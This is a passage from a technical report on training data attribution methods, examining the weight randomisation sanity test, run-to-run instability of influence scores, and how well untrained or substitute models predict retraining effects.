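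$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between example $i$'s two ranks. For method 1, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. The untrained model gives nearly the same ranking as the trained one, and the method fails. For method 2 they add up to 22, which gives 1 - 132/120 = -0.1, and the method passes.

Five examples are far too few for a real test, because two random orderings of five items have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

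### Results on small classifiers

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), questions to be sorted by the type of answer (TREC), news items (AG News), and two tables of numerical measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They trained a softmax regression and at least one neural network on each. Most of the networks were tiny, with about 1,000 parameters in those for the tables and fewer than 30,000 in the recurrent networks for text. The training sets had 423 to 6,000 examples. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times, with 500 queries each time.

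The test covered three groups of scores. The simplest compare the raw inputs by distance, cosine or dot product. The second group applies the same measures to the hidden activations, from either the last hidden layer or all of them. The third group has five scores that use gradients: influence functions, RelatIF (a normalised influence function), the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine, and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. The table gives the absolute value of the average correlation for one neural network on each of five datasets.

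| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG News | Vehicle | Segment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, any measure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Failed |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.60 | Passed |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Failed |
| All hidden layers, cosine | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.77 | Failed |
| All hidden layers, dot product | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.72 | Failed |
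| Influence function | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Passed |
| Gradient dot product | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Passed |
| Gradient cosine | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Passed |

All five gradient-based scores, including influence functions, passed the test. Their average correlations were within 0.08 of zero for all 13 combinations of dataset and model. The raw-input scores were bound to fail because they don't use the model.

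The results for hidden activations varied widely with the dataset. On Vehicle, the dot product of activations from all layers ranked the training examples almost identically whether or not the network had been trained. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12. A method that passes on one dataset may therefore fail badly on another. Hanawa and colleagues were also a little generous in their verdicts. They gave no exact cutoff and passed the last-layer cosine even though its correlation on Segment was 0.60.

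These are small classifiers from before 2021, and none of them generates text. The largest was MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million parameters. Even for this network, the evidence on influence functions is unclear. Hanawa and colleagues write that they left influence functions out because the matrix inverse took too long to compute, but their results include a correlation for them.

Some of the near-zero correlations are also surprisingly low. In softmax regression, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs times the cosine of the error signals. Whatever the weights, the error cosine is at least 0.5 for two examples with the same label and at most 0.5 for two with different labels. If the query keeps its label, both models should therefore tend to rank training images with that label near the top. With ten equally common digits, two rankings that put the same tenth of the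 images first and ordered the rest at random would have a correlation of 0.27. The reported correlation for softmax regression on MNIST is within 0.03 of zero.

The correlations may be low because the query's label changed between the two rankings. The test gives the query its predicted label, but the definition doesn't specify whether the untrained ranking uses the trained model's prediction or the untrained model's. An untrained model's predictions are more or less arbitrary, so if the test uses them, the untrained ranking would usually put images of a different digit first. The correlation would then average about zero even if both rankings reflected only matching labels. If this happened, the low correlations are weaker evidence that the estimates depend on learning than they appear.

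Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran the same test on BERT, a pretrained language model they turned into a classifier. They computed gradients for its last linear layer only. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between the trained and untrained models was 0.018 for influence functions and also close to zero for every other method. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was -0.296 for influence functions and -0.290 for the gradient dot product, but only -0.021 for the normalised version of each.

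A correlation of -0.296 means the untrained model's ranking was partly the reverse of the trained model's, so the two were still related. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found this curious and didn't explain it, but they counted it against the methods that don't normalise gradients.

### Whether the top example looks right

Hanawa and colleagues also wanted to know whether the top-ranked training example would convince a user as an explanation. Their identical class test requires that example to have the same class as the model's prediction for the query. If the model classifies an image as a cat, the top-ranked example should also be a cat.

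For the identical subclass test, each dataset's classes were randomly merged into two groups, and a model was trained to tell the groups apart. A score succeeds on a query if the training example it ranks highest comes from the query's original class, not just its group. A picture of a frog is a poor explanation for how a model classified a cat, even if the model was only trained to put both in the same group. The table gives the average success rates for seven of the scores.

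| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions passed the randomisation test but did worse here than a comparison of raw inputs that doesn't use the model. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that a randomly chosen training example would be of the right class one time in $C$ if there are $C$ equally common classes. For the convolutional networks, influence functions chose an example of the right class 9% of the time on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, about the same as random choice with ten classes.

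Hanawa and colleagues attribute the poor results without normalisation to a few training examples whose very large gradients dominate the rankings. When the score is a dot product, a large enough gradient can outweigh a poor match in direction. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A training image of the same class with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. An image of another class with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5 and ranks above it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw the same problem with BERT, where training examples with high losses dominated the influence rankings for many queries.

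This explanation fits some results better than others. Normalising the influence function raised its success rate on the identical class test from 9% to 82% for the convolutional network on MNIST, and from 24% to 100% for the recurrent network on AG News. But for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it rose only from 10% to 12%. Normalising the Fisher kernel on that same network raised its rate from 20% to 93%, and the plain gradient cosine reached 99%. The three normalised measures differ only in the matrix between the two gradients, so the remaining problem on CIFAR-10 probably lies in the inverse Hessian or in how Hanawa and colleagues approximated it.

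The gradient cosine's near-perfect result on the identical class test doesn't require much learning. Hanawa and colleagues attribute it to the error signals, which never point in opposing directions for two examples of the same class. This is also true of an untrained model. On images, the gradient cosine would get a perfect score even for softmax regression with all weights at zero, because it would still rank an example of the query's class first.

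In the identical subclass test, the labels no longer distinguish a cat from a frog in the same group, and Hanawa and colleagues found that the error signals alone did no better than chance. The gradient cosine's score of 0.753 must therefore depend on other parts of the gradient. Some of that score could still come from resemblance between the inputs, since the cosine of the raw inputs scored 0.621 without any model.

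## What passing or failing the test shows

A method that gave every training example a random number would pass the weight randomisation test. Its rankings from the trained and untrained models would have an average correlation of zero, which is the ideal result. The test can rule out methods that ignore the weights, but a pass doesn't show that a ranking contains any information. Noise could explain both why Hanawa and colleagues' influence functions passed and why, for two of their image networks, the top-ranked example had the right class no more often than a randomly chosen one.

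In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated noise scores close to the lowest expected value on a standard index of image similarity. Noisy saliency maps therefore do very well on the test. They suggest that this partly explains the good results of plain gradient maps, which are noisy in deep networks.

A method that is only partly noise also gets a better result than it should. If the noise in the two sets of scores is independent, the observed correlation is roughly

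$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{underlying}}\,\sqrt{r_T\, r_U},$$

where $r_T$ is the correlation between two scorings of the trained model and $r_U$ the same for the untrained model. Suppose the noise-free rankings from the two models have a correlation of 0.8, a clear failure. If scoring either model again reproduces its own ranking with a correlation of only 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the method seems to pass.

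### Reference correlations

A low correlation between influence estimates from a trained and an untrained model is hard to interpret until we know how high it could have been. Three other comparisons help us judge that.

Scoring the same model twice measures estimation noise. Many methods involve random choices, such as the matrix TRAK uses to compress gradients, and a new choice should leave the ranking nearly unchanged. A method without random choices automatically gets a correlation of 1, but its scores may still depend on arbitrary settings. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021) computed exact inverse Hessians for small image classifiers. They had to add a damping constant to make each Hessian invertible, and slightly changing that constant changed the influence scores a lot.

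Comparing the influence rankings from two models trained on the same data with different seeds shows how much of a ranking another training run would reproduce. If the rankings from two trained models have a correlation of 0.3, and those from a trained and an untrained model have a correlation of 0.28, nearly everything reproducible about the ranking was there before training. Without the 0.3 for comparison, 0.28 might look low enough to pass the test.

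Comparing the influence rankings from two untrained models with different random weights measures the architectural component. If the rankings agree closely, the texts and the architecture largely determine the ranking before training, and a low correlation with the trained model's ranking means that training replaced it with a different one. If the untrained models disagree, random weights alone can change the ranking. The trained model's ranking could then be just as arbitrary, and its low correlation with theirs wouldn't show that learning had any effect.

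The table below shows the main patterns. The scheme is this report's own synthesis, and "high" and "low" have no agreed cutoffs.

| Pattern | Same model, scored twice | Two trained models | Two untrained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Learned and reproducible | High | High | Either | Low |
| Learned but peculiar to one run | High | Low | Either | Low |
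| Insensitive to the weights | High | High | High | High |

A ranking that is peculiar to one training run is the hardest to interpret, because it could be meaningless. For example, a method that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would give identical scores whenever it was run on the same model and unrelated scores for any other model. To tell such scores from a real quirk of one run, researchers would have to intervene, such as by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining with the original run's seed.

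Scores that are insensitive to the weights can still be useful. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that scores from randomly initialised networks, particularly TRAK scores, predicted the effects of retraining better than chance. But if an untrained model gives the same scores, they aren't evidence of what a particular model learned.

### How much scores vary between training runs

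Karthikeyan K and Søgaard measured this variation. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and the letter A from B, using about 800. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and the batch size one at a time. For each of 200 test images, they ranked all the training images with two models and compared the rankings, then averaged the results over six pairs of models. The table shows their results for different initial weights. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% of their top tenth.

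| Method | Rank correlation, digits | Shared top tenth, digits | Rank correlation, letters | Shared top tenth, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.00 | 12% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% | 0.94 | 63% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.91 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.82 | 35% |

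Influence functions gave almost unrelated rankings for two models that differed only in their initial weights. When only the data order differed, the correlation on digits was still just 0.07. A low correlation between a trained and an untrained model would therefore not be evidence here that the estimates depend on what the model learned, because two trained models also disagree. Leave-one-out retraining, the usual benchmark for influence scores, also gave results that changed from run to run.

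The gradient similarities look much more reproducible, but both tasks had only two classes. Two rankings that put the query's class first and ordered the examples within each class at random would have a correlation of 0.75. The labels could therefore explain much of the agreement, and an untrained model's gradients depend on the same labels. The labels can't explain all of it, because such rankings would share only 20% of their top tenth, and the measured overlap was 35% to 63%. Resemblance between the images could account for some of the rest. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard didn't include an untrained model, which would have shown how much of this agreement existed before training.

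Even reproducible scores can identify the wrong examples. Representer point selection scores a training example by multiplying the model's error on it by the similarity between its last hidden activations and those of the test example. On the letters, its rankings had a correlation of 0.90 across initialisations. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard then added a small mark to some training images of A, relabelled them as B, and trained 20 models. The altered training images should cause a model to classify marked test images of A as B, but representer point selection failed to identify those training images, even after averaging over all 20 models.

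In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether one training example's effect on a test image can be distinguished from the variation between training runs. They trained small networks on 150 images of three digits and on 500 photographs. For each training example, they compared ten runs that included it with ten that left it out, using the last five checkpoints of each run. They then calculated a p-value for every pair of training and test images. A high p-value meant that the effect was small compared with the variation between runs.

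With different initial weights, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. The averages for influence functions were similar, at 0.352 and 0.575. These averages are better for comparing methods than for judging significance, because noise should average 0.5 in a well-calibrated test, and the leave-one-out average on the photographs was well above that. When all runs started from the same weights and only the batches differed, the leave-one-out average on the digits fell to 0.025. The leave-one-out average was 0.786 for a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, even though only about 600,000 of its weights were trained.

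Gradient cosine was far more stable than retraining, with an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence and warn against methods that are "unreasonably stable" when the true effects are not stable. A score that ignored the model would be perfectly stable, so the comparison with an untrained model is necessary whether agreement between seeds is high or low.

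The gradient dot product did fairly well in Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's experiment but had an average p-value of 0.363 in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on digits. The two experiments used different datasets and different measures. If one training run ends with larger errors than another, all its gradient scores may be larger, which adds variation for every pair without changing the order of the examples.

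An example's position in the training order can also affect its influence score. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier on two data orders that differed only in where the first two images of one class appeared. The first of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all selected sets of influential examples that were inconsistent across several seeds.

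Their own method, f-INE, tries to separate an example's influence from this randomness. At many points during training, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the example and of another that doesn't. This gives two groups of similarities, and the score measures how easily a cutoff can separate them. If the cutoff misclassifies a fraction $\alpha$ of one group and $\beta$ of the other, the score is

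$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. If both error rates are 16%, the score is about 2, the value for two normal curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The method tries many cutoffs and keeps the score with the largest magnitude.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it three times on instruction data with planted examples that were subtly critical of Joe Biden or of abortion. For each example, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across runs by the size of its average score. This ratio was on average 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS, a version of TracIn that averages gradient cosines. However, the measure may favour f-INE, because the ratio becomes large when the average score is near zero, and f-INE keeps the largest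 score over many cutoffs, which pushes its scores away from zero. All three runs also started from the same pretrained weights, so the result provides little evidence about variation between pretraining runs.

Influence functions are stable in some settings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to their synthetic training tasks, reports a stability of 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK across different seeds and checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their training, which may raise these figures. For language-model pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues computed influence with a single seed and list this as a limitation. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) don't regard the variation as a fault. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, they aim to predict how the data affect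 the whole distribution of outputs over training runs.

### When failing is misleading

A method can also fail the test even though it depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can cause this. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit is blank apart from the digit. A map from a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map from a random network may highlight it too, since there is nothing else to highlight, and the two maps then match.

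To show this, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which ones were incomplete. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, now gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on intact digits. In another experiment, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from one group. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure shows how strongly the architecture shapes the maps for one combination of method and task, not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

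The same objection applies to training examples. Suppose the query is a sentence naming the capital of Poland, and one training passage states the fact in nearly the same words. The method may rank that passage first for an untrained model because of the shared tokens, and first for a trained model because the model learned the fact from it. The method would then fail the test on this query, even if its rankings for other queries changed a great deal with training.

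Binder and colleagues criticise cascading randomisation because it starts at the output and leaves the lower layers trained for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make it affect the output, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more of what the trained layers compute. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. The maps also barely changed, as we should expect if the model still computes much the same thing.

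Large activations also tend to remain important when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least five times as large as another group of the same size, the smaller group has at most about a 6% chance of making a bigger positive contribution to a randomised unit.

These objections apply only partly to training examples. Hanawa and colleagues replaced all the weights at once, so trained lower layers can't explain a failure in their test. They could explain one if someone randomised only the upper half of a language model, because skip connections would carry learned features up to the output. In a fully random model, skip connections still carry information about each token upwards, but this preserves similarity between the texts themselves, which the test is supposed to detect. Large activations could affect either version of the test,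 since they produce large gradients and can push the same examples up every ranking.

Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test and a test of accuracy ranked methods differently. In the accuracy test, they blurred the parts of each photograph that a map scored highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test but worse on the randomisation test. The equivalent test for training data is to remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, and its results could also conflict with those of the randomisation test. BM25, for instance, would fail the weight randomisation test even though removing the examples it selected hurt Park and colleagues' model.

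According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients, which they helped develop, passes the test when the comparison includes the signs of the pixel scores. Their objection applies fully to influence estimates, because the sign of an influence score separates training examples that support an answer from those that work against it.

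Defenders of the test can accept most of these criticisms because they mean the test as a minimum requirement. Adebayo and colleagues claimed only that methods that fail it are inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging a model or explaining what it learned. The critics don't dispute this basic idea. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

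If a good method can fail the test because of the task, the test works better as a requirement for evidence than as a minimum requirement for methods. When an untrained model ranks the same passages at the top for a query as the trained model does, that list can't support a claim about what the trained model learned, whether the problem lies in the method or in the query.

### Choosing what to compare

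The result also depends on how we compare the rankings. In Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's experiment on digits, the influence-function rankings had a rank correlation of 0.01 but shared 26% of their top tenth, well above the 10% expected by chance. The overlap shows that the rankings were related, even though they were almost uncorrelated.

A few examples with large gradients could produce this pattern. Imagine 1,000 training examples, 200 of which have large scores whose signs are random in each model. In the first model, about 100 of the 200 are positive and fill the top tenth. About half of those are positive again in the second model, so the two top tenths share about half their examples. The rank correlation is still zero on average, because a large score is as likely to move to the bottom as to stay at the top. If we ignored the signs, the same 200 examples would rank first in both models,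 giving a correlation of 0.48 even if the order within each group were random, so the same pair of models could pass or fail depending on whether we count the signs.

With a large training set, rank correlation barely depends on the few examples people read. Swapping the top ten of a million texts with the bottom ten would still leave a correlation of 0.9999. It is more worrying for the weight randomisation test if a trained and an untrained model return the same ten texts but order the other 999,990 independently, because the correlation would be about zero and the method would pass. Two top tens chosen at random from a million texts would share only 0.0001 texts on average, so even one shared text would be worth investigating.

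Overlap at the top is also an imperfect measure, because small changes in the scores can move many examples in or out of a short list. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found this in a regression that gave weights to 75 features rather than to training examples. Across different samples of 2,000 prompts, the full sets of weights had a cosine of about 0.8, but the top-five lists shared only two to four features. Near-duplicate training examples can also replace each other in a list without changing its meaning. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, grouping the synthetic tasks by the process that generated them raised the stability of influence functions from 0.85 to 0.91.

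Examples with large gradients can make either result misleading. If very long texts have the largest gradients in both the trained and the untrained model, they may top both lists, and the method fails. If the trained model has its largest gradients on texts it predicts badly, the lists differ and the method passes, even though the same few texts may top the list for every query. Such a list depends on what the model learned but doesn't explain any particular answer. Comparing one model's lists for unrelated queries would reveal the problem.

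Averaging over queries can hide a relationship too. In a two-class task, strong positive and negative correlations can cancel out if the label changes between the two models for half the queries. A histogram of the per-query correlations would show two peaks instead of one around zero.

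## Scores from untrained and substitute models

The weight randomisation test doesn't measure how well an untrained model's scores predict the effects of training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, along with scores from a substitute model. They did so because companies rarely release the weights of their commercial models, and outsiders often can't afford to train a large model.

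### Random weights

One set of experiments applied four influence methods to models with random weights: influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and representer point selection. The models were a logistic regression and a three-layer network for the MNIST digits, and ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, for telling photographs of cats from those of dogs. TracIn used a single set of weights, which reduces it to a gradient dot product.

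The researchers measured success in two ways. The first was the LDS, with 5,000 training images, 500 queries and 50 random halves of the training data. For the second, they changed the labels of 10% of a set of 1,000 images and scored each image's influence on itself. Mislabelled images should tend to score higher, because little else in the data supports their labels. They then calculated the AUC, which is how often a mislabelled image outscored a correctly labelled one and would be 0.5 for guessing.

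TRAK did best, with an LDS significantly above zero and an AUC above 0.5. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance on both measures, but by less. Representer point selection did about as well as guessing.

The size of these effects is hard to judge because the paper shows them only as bars without printed values and has no matching bars for trained models. With 100 mislabelled images and 900 correct ones, a useless score would often fall about 0.03 above or below 0.5, so a small advantage would mean little. Small LDS values are also uncertain. In *dattri* (2024), Deng, Li and colleagues found that the LDS on MNIST and on the cats and dogs changed little with the seed or the choice of subsets, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero. The software library described in that paper supplied retrained models for the substitute experiments below.

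Influence scores from an untrained network can partly predict the results of retraining on a subset of the data, because they still reflect input similarity and matching labels. A model trained on a subset with more images that resemble the query and share its label will usually be more confident about the query.

TRAK could find wrong labels among the digits in a similar way. Its curvature correction gives an example a high influence on itself if few other examples have similar gradients. The gradient for a picture of a 3 labelled 8 depends on both the pixels and the label, and few other training images pair a 3 with the label 8. Because this unusual pairing is in the dataset, TRAK may be able to detect it even with random weights.

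TRAK's results improved as Zhang and colleagues averaged over more untrained networks, up to 100 for the digits. Learning can't explain the improvement, since the networks were untrained. Averaging reduces the noise from each network's particular weights and leaves the architectural component, which approaches the fixed neural tangent kernel in very wide networks. If this component accounts for 5% of the variation in one network's scores and the rest is independent noise, the scores have a correlation of 0.22 with the component, and averaging over 100 networks raises it to 0.92. Noise reduction could also explain some of the improvement from averaging trained models.

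In another test, the researchers trained the three-layer network on 500 images of digits or clothes. For each of 100 test images that the network classified correctly, they removed the highest-scoring training images and retrained to see whether the prediction changed. All four methods beat random removal even when the scores came from random weights, this time including representer point selection. Giving high scores to training images with the same label as the test image could be enough to produce this result too. With ten equally common classes, each class has about 50 training images. Removing 40 images at random takes out about four from the test image's class, whereas removing 40 from that class leaves only about ten.

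### GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also compared the publicly released GPT-2 language model (124 million parameters) with a copy fine-tuned on 4,656 samples of Wikipedia text. They used TRAK scores from each version to predict the outputs of models fine-tuned on random halves of those samples. The LDS was 0.1821 for the released model and 0.1613 for the fine-tuned one.

The released model had no fine-tuning on these samples, yet its scores predicted the effects of fine-tuning better than the fine-tuned model's scores did. The gap is small, and another experiment in the same paper gives 0.1689 for fine-tuned GPT-2. The two versions were also about equally useful for selecting data. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the 60% of samples that either version scored highest led to a lower loss than fine-tuning it on a random selection.

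But the released model's developers had already pretrained it on a large collection of web pages, so its gradients reflected features it had learned there. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning added little or nothing useful to the scores. Measuring how much pretraining contributed would require a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The paper's discussion mentions "randomly initialized or only pre-trained language models", but its experiments with random weights used only the three image classifiers.

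### Substitutes with different architectures

In the remaining experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute model on the target model's data, computed TRAK scores from it, and measured how well those scores predicted the outputs of retrained copies of the target. The table shows the results when the target was ResNet-9.

| Substitute | Parameters | LDS | LDS after imitating the target |
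|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9-Wide | 7.56 million | 0.3242 | 0.3338 |
| ResNet-9 (same design as the target) | 4.83 million | 0.3235 | 0.3316 |
| ResNet-9-Small | 1.21 million | 0.2835 | 0.3124 |
| ResNet-9-Deep | 11.02 million | 0.2773 | 0.2695 |
| TinyResNet | 73,000 | 0.2118 | 0.2077 |
| Plain convolutional network | 268,000 | 0.1367 | 0.1181 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 0.0994 | 0.1050 |
| Logistic regression | 6,000 | 0.0541 | 0.0541 |
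| Three-layer network | 197,000 | 0.0515 | 0.0661 |

ResNet-9-Deep had nearly three times the LDS of ResNet-18, although they have almost the same number of parameters. TinyResNet did twice as well as ResNet-18 with less than 1% of its parameters. The researchers conclude that a substitute's architecture matters more than its size. However, ResNet-18 has the same kind of skip connections as ResNet-9, so belonging to the same broad family is evidently not enough to make a model a good substitute.

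The results for a music generator fit this conclusion less well. The six-layer target had an LDS of 0.4578 when used as its own substitute. A three-layer version scored almost as high, at 0.4480, but a nine-layer version scored only 0.2872. For GPT-2, a compressed six-layer version scored 0.1645, close to the 0.1689 from GPT-2 itself, and a model with 3.7 million parameters trained on simple stories scored 0.1039.

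The table's last column shows results for substitutes that also learned to imitate the target's output probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. The researchers kept only substitutes whose outputs on the test data had moved closer to the target's. Across the three targets, imitation raised the LDS for eight substitutes, lowered it for six and left one unchanged. No change was larger than 0.03. The researchers point out that two models can make very similar predictions and still have very different gradients.

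This is some evidence that influence scores depend on more than a model's predictions. It doesn't show that they depend little on learning, because every substitute had already learned from the same data as the target. Imitation may also have had little left to add. Since the LDS measures the effect of data on a kind of model rather than one particular model, a good substitute needn't have learned the same things as any single copy of the target.

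### Small models that perform no better than chance

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes in the training data affect small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes on ten different collections of text. Some contained one kind of text, such as Wikipedia articles or books. Selection algorithms chose others, including one made up of the text expected to hurt performance most. For each collection, they compared a small model's loss on six test sets with that of a 760-million-parameter model.

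A small model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, predicted the large model's losses well. A linear fit to the small model's losses explained 99% of the variation in the large model's losses ($R^2 = 0.99$) on ordinary web text and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. On two other test sets, $R^2$ was 0.97.

Some small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy doesn't. For example, if better training data raises the probability of the correct ending from 10% to 20% but a wrong ending remains more likely, the model has a lower loss but still answers incorrectly.

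These models had learned a great deal, though. A model that gave each of the 50,368 tokens in their vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, while the 57-million-parameter models had losses of roughly 4 to 5 on HellaSwag. Guessing on a multiple-choice test is therefore very different from having random weights, and the experiment doesn't show how well an untrained language model would predict the effects of data.

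Small models were less predictive of the large model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia excerpts. $R^2$ was 0.65 for the 57-million-parameter model and 0.46 for a smaller one trained with 1/370 of the large model's computation. The smallest models were also less reliable on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Small and large models responded similarly on the great majority of individual HellaSwag passages, but their losses had little relationship on many SQuAD questions.

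Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores from image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict how the widest classifier would respond to retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used a network 1,000 times smaller. On the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, the LDS fell sharply only when the network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

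The rankings agreed much less. On CIFAR-10, the scores from a network about 1,000 times smaller than the widest had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the widest network's scores. For the smallest network, it was 0.14. The researchers also scored 80 million texts by their overall effect on a test set, using language models with 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters. The rank correlations between sizes were 0.16 to 0.28 for LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and only 0.05 to 0.09 for SQuAD. Yet the largest model did much better on both tests when trained on texts selected with any of the three sizes than when trained on random texts.

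Some of this disagreement could be noise, since the researchers don't report how closely two sets of scores from models of the same size agree. They averaged over eight networks of each width for the images but only three models of each size for the texts. Models of different sizes may also have given high scores to the same kind of text but not to the same individual texts. In one set of samples from the texts scored most helpful for SQuAD at each size, all three were in question-and-answer form: an interview about reincarnation, a quiz about Australia, and a town's answers to residents. Other samples, such as a list of printer models, fit this pattern less well.

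One version of TRAK leaves out the factor that measures the model's error on each training example. When a model is very confident, this factor can be zero for many examples, which drastically lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Leaving it out didn't make the influence scores less predictive and often made them more so. This error is one of the main ways an influence score depends on what the model learned, so a method can lose part of that dependence and still predict the results of retraining just as well.

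### How an untrained model can predict retraining and still disagree with a trained one

The results from untrained models may be compatible with the near-zero rank correlations that Hanawa and colleagues found between trained and untrained scores, although the two findings seem to conflict. Hanawa and colleagues didn't measure how well the untrained scores predicted retraining, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how closely the untrained scores matched the trained ones.

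One reason is that LDS values are often low. If two sets of predictions have correlations $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ with the actual outputs, the lowest possible correlation between the two sets is

$$\rho_A\rho_B - \sqrt{(1-\rho_A^2)(1-\rho_B^2)}.$$

If two methods' scores each correlate at 0.2 with retraining results, their correlation with each other can be as low as -0.92. Two methods can therefore both predict retraining with modest success even if their scores have little or nothing in common.

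A high LDS is compatible with a rank correlation near zero, because a few examples can determine the predictions. In an invented example, the training set has two cats and eight dogs, and the query is a cat. The trained model scores the cats 5 and 4 and the dogs from -0.1 down to -0.8 in steps of 0.1. The untrained model also puts the cats first but reverses the order within each class, so the cats score 4 and 5 and the dogs run from -0.8 up to -0.1. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is -0.03, which is low enough to pass the weight randomisation test easily.

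If the trained model's scores are exactly right, the output after retraining on any subset of the training data equals the sum of the scores of the examples in that subset.

| Training subset | Output after retraining | Untrained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both cats and dogs 1 to 3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Both cats and dogs 6 to 8 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Cat 1 and dogs 1 to 4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Cat 2 and dogs 5 to 8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
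| Dogs 1 to 5 | -1.5 | -3.0 |
| Dogs 4 to 8 | -3.0 | -1.5 |

The untrained model puts two subsets in the wrong order exactly when they have the same number of cats. Its LDS over these six subsets is 0.83. Over all 252 subsets of five images, the ordinary correlation between its predictions and the outputs is 0.95. Almost all the variation in the outputs comes from the number of cats. The rank correlation is low because it gives the same weight to a swap between two dogs as to a swap between a dog and a cat, and most of the images are dogs.

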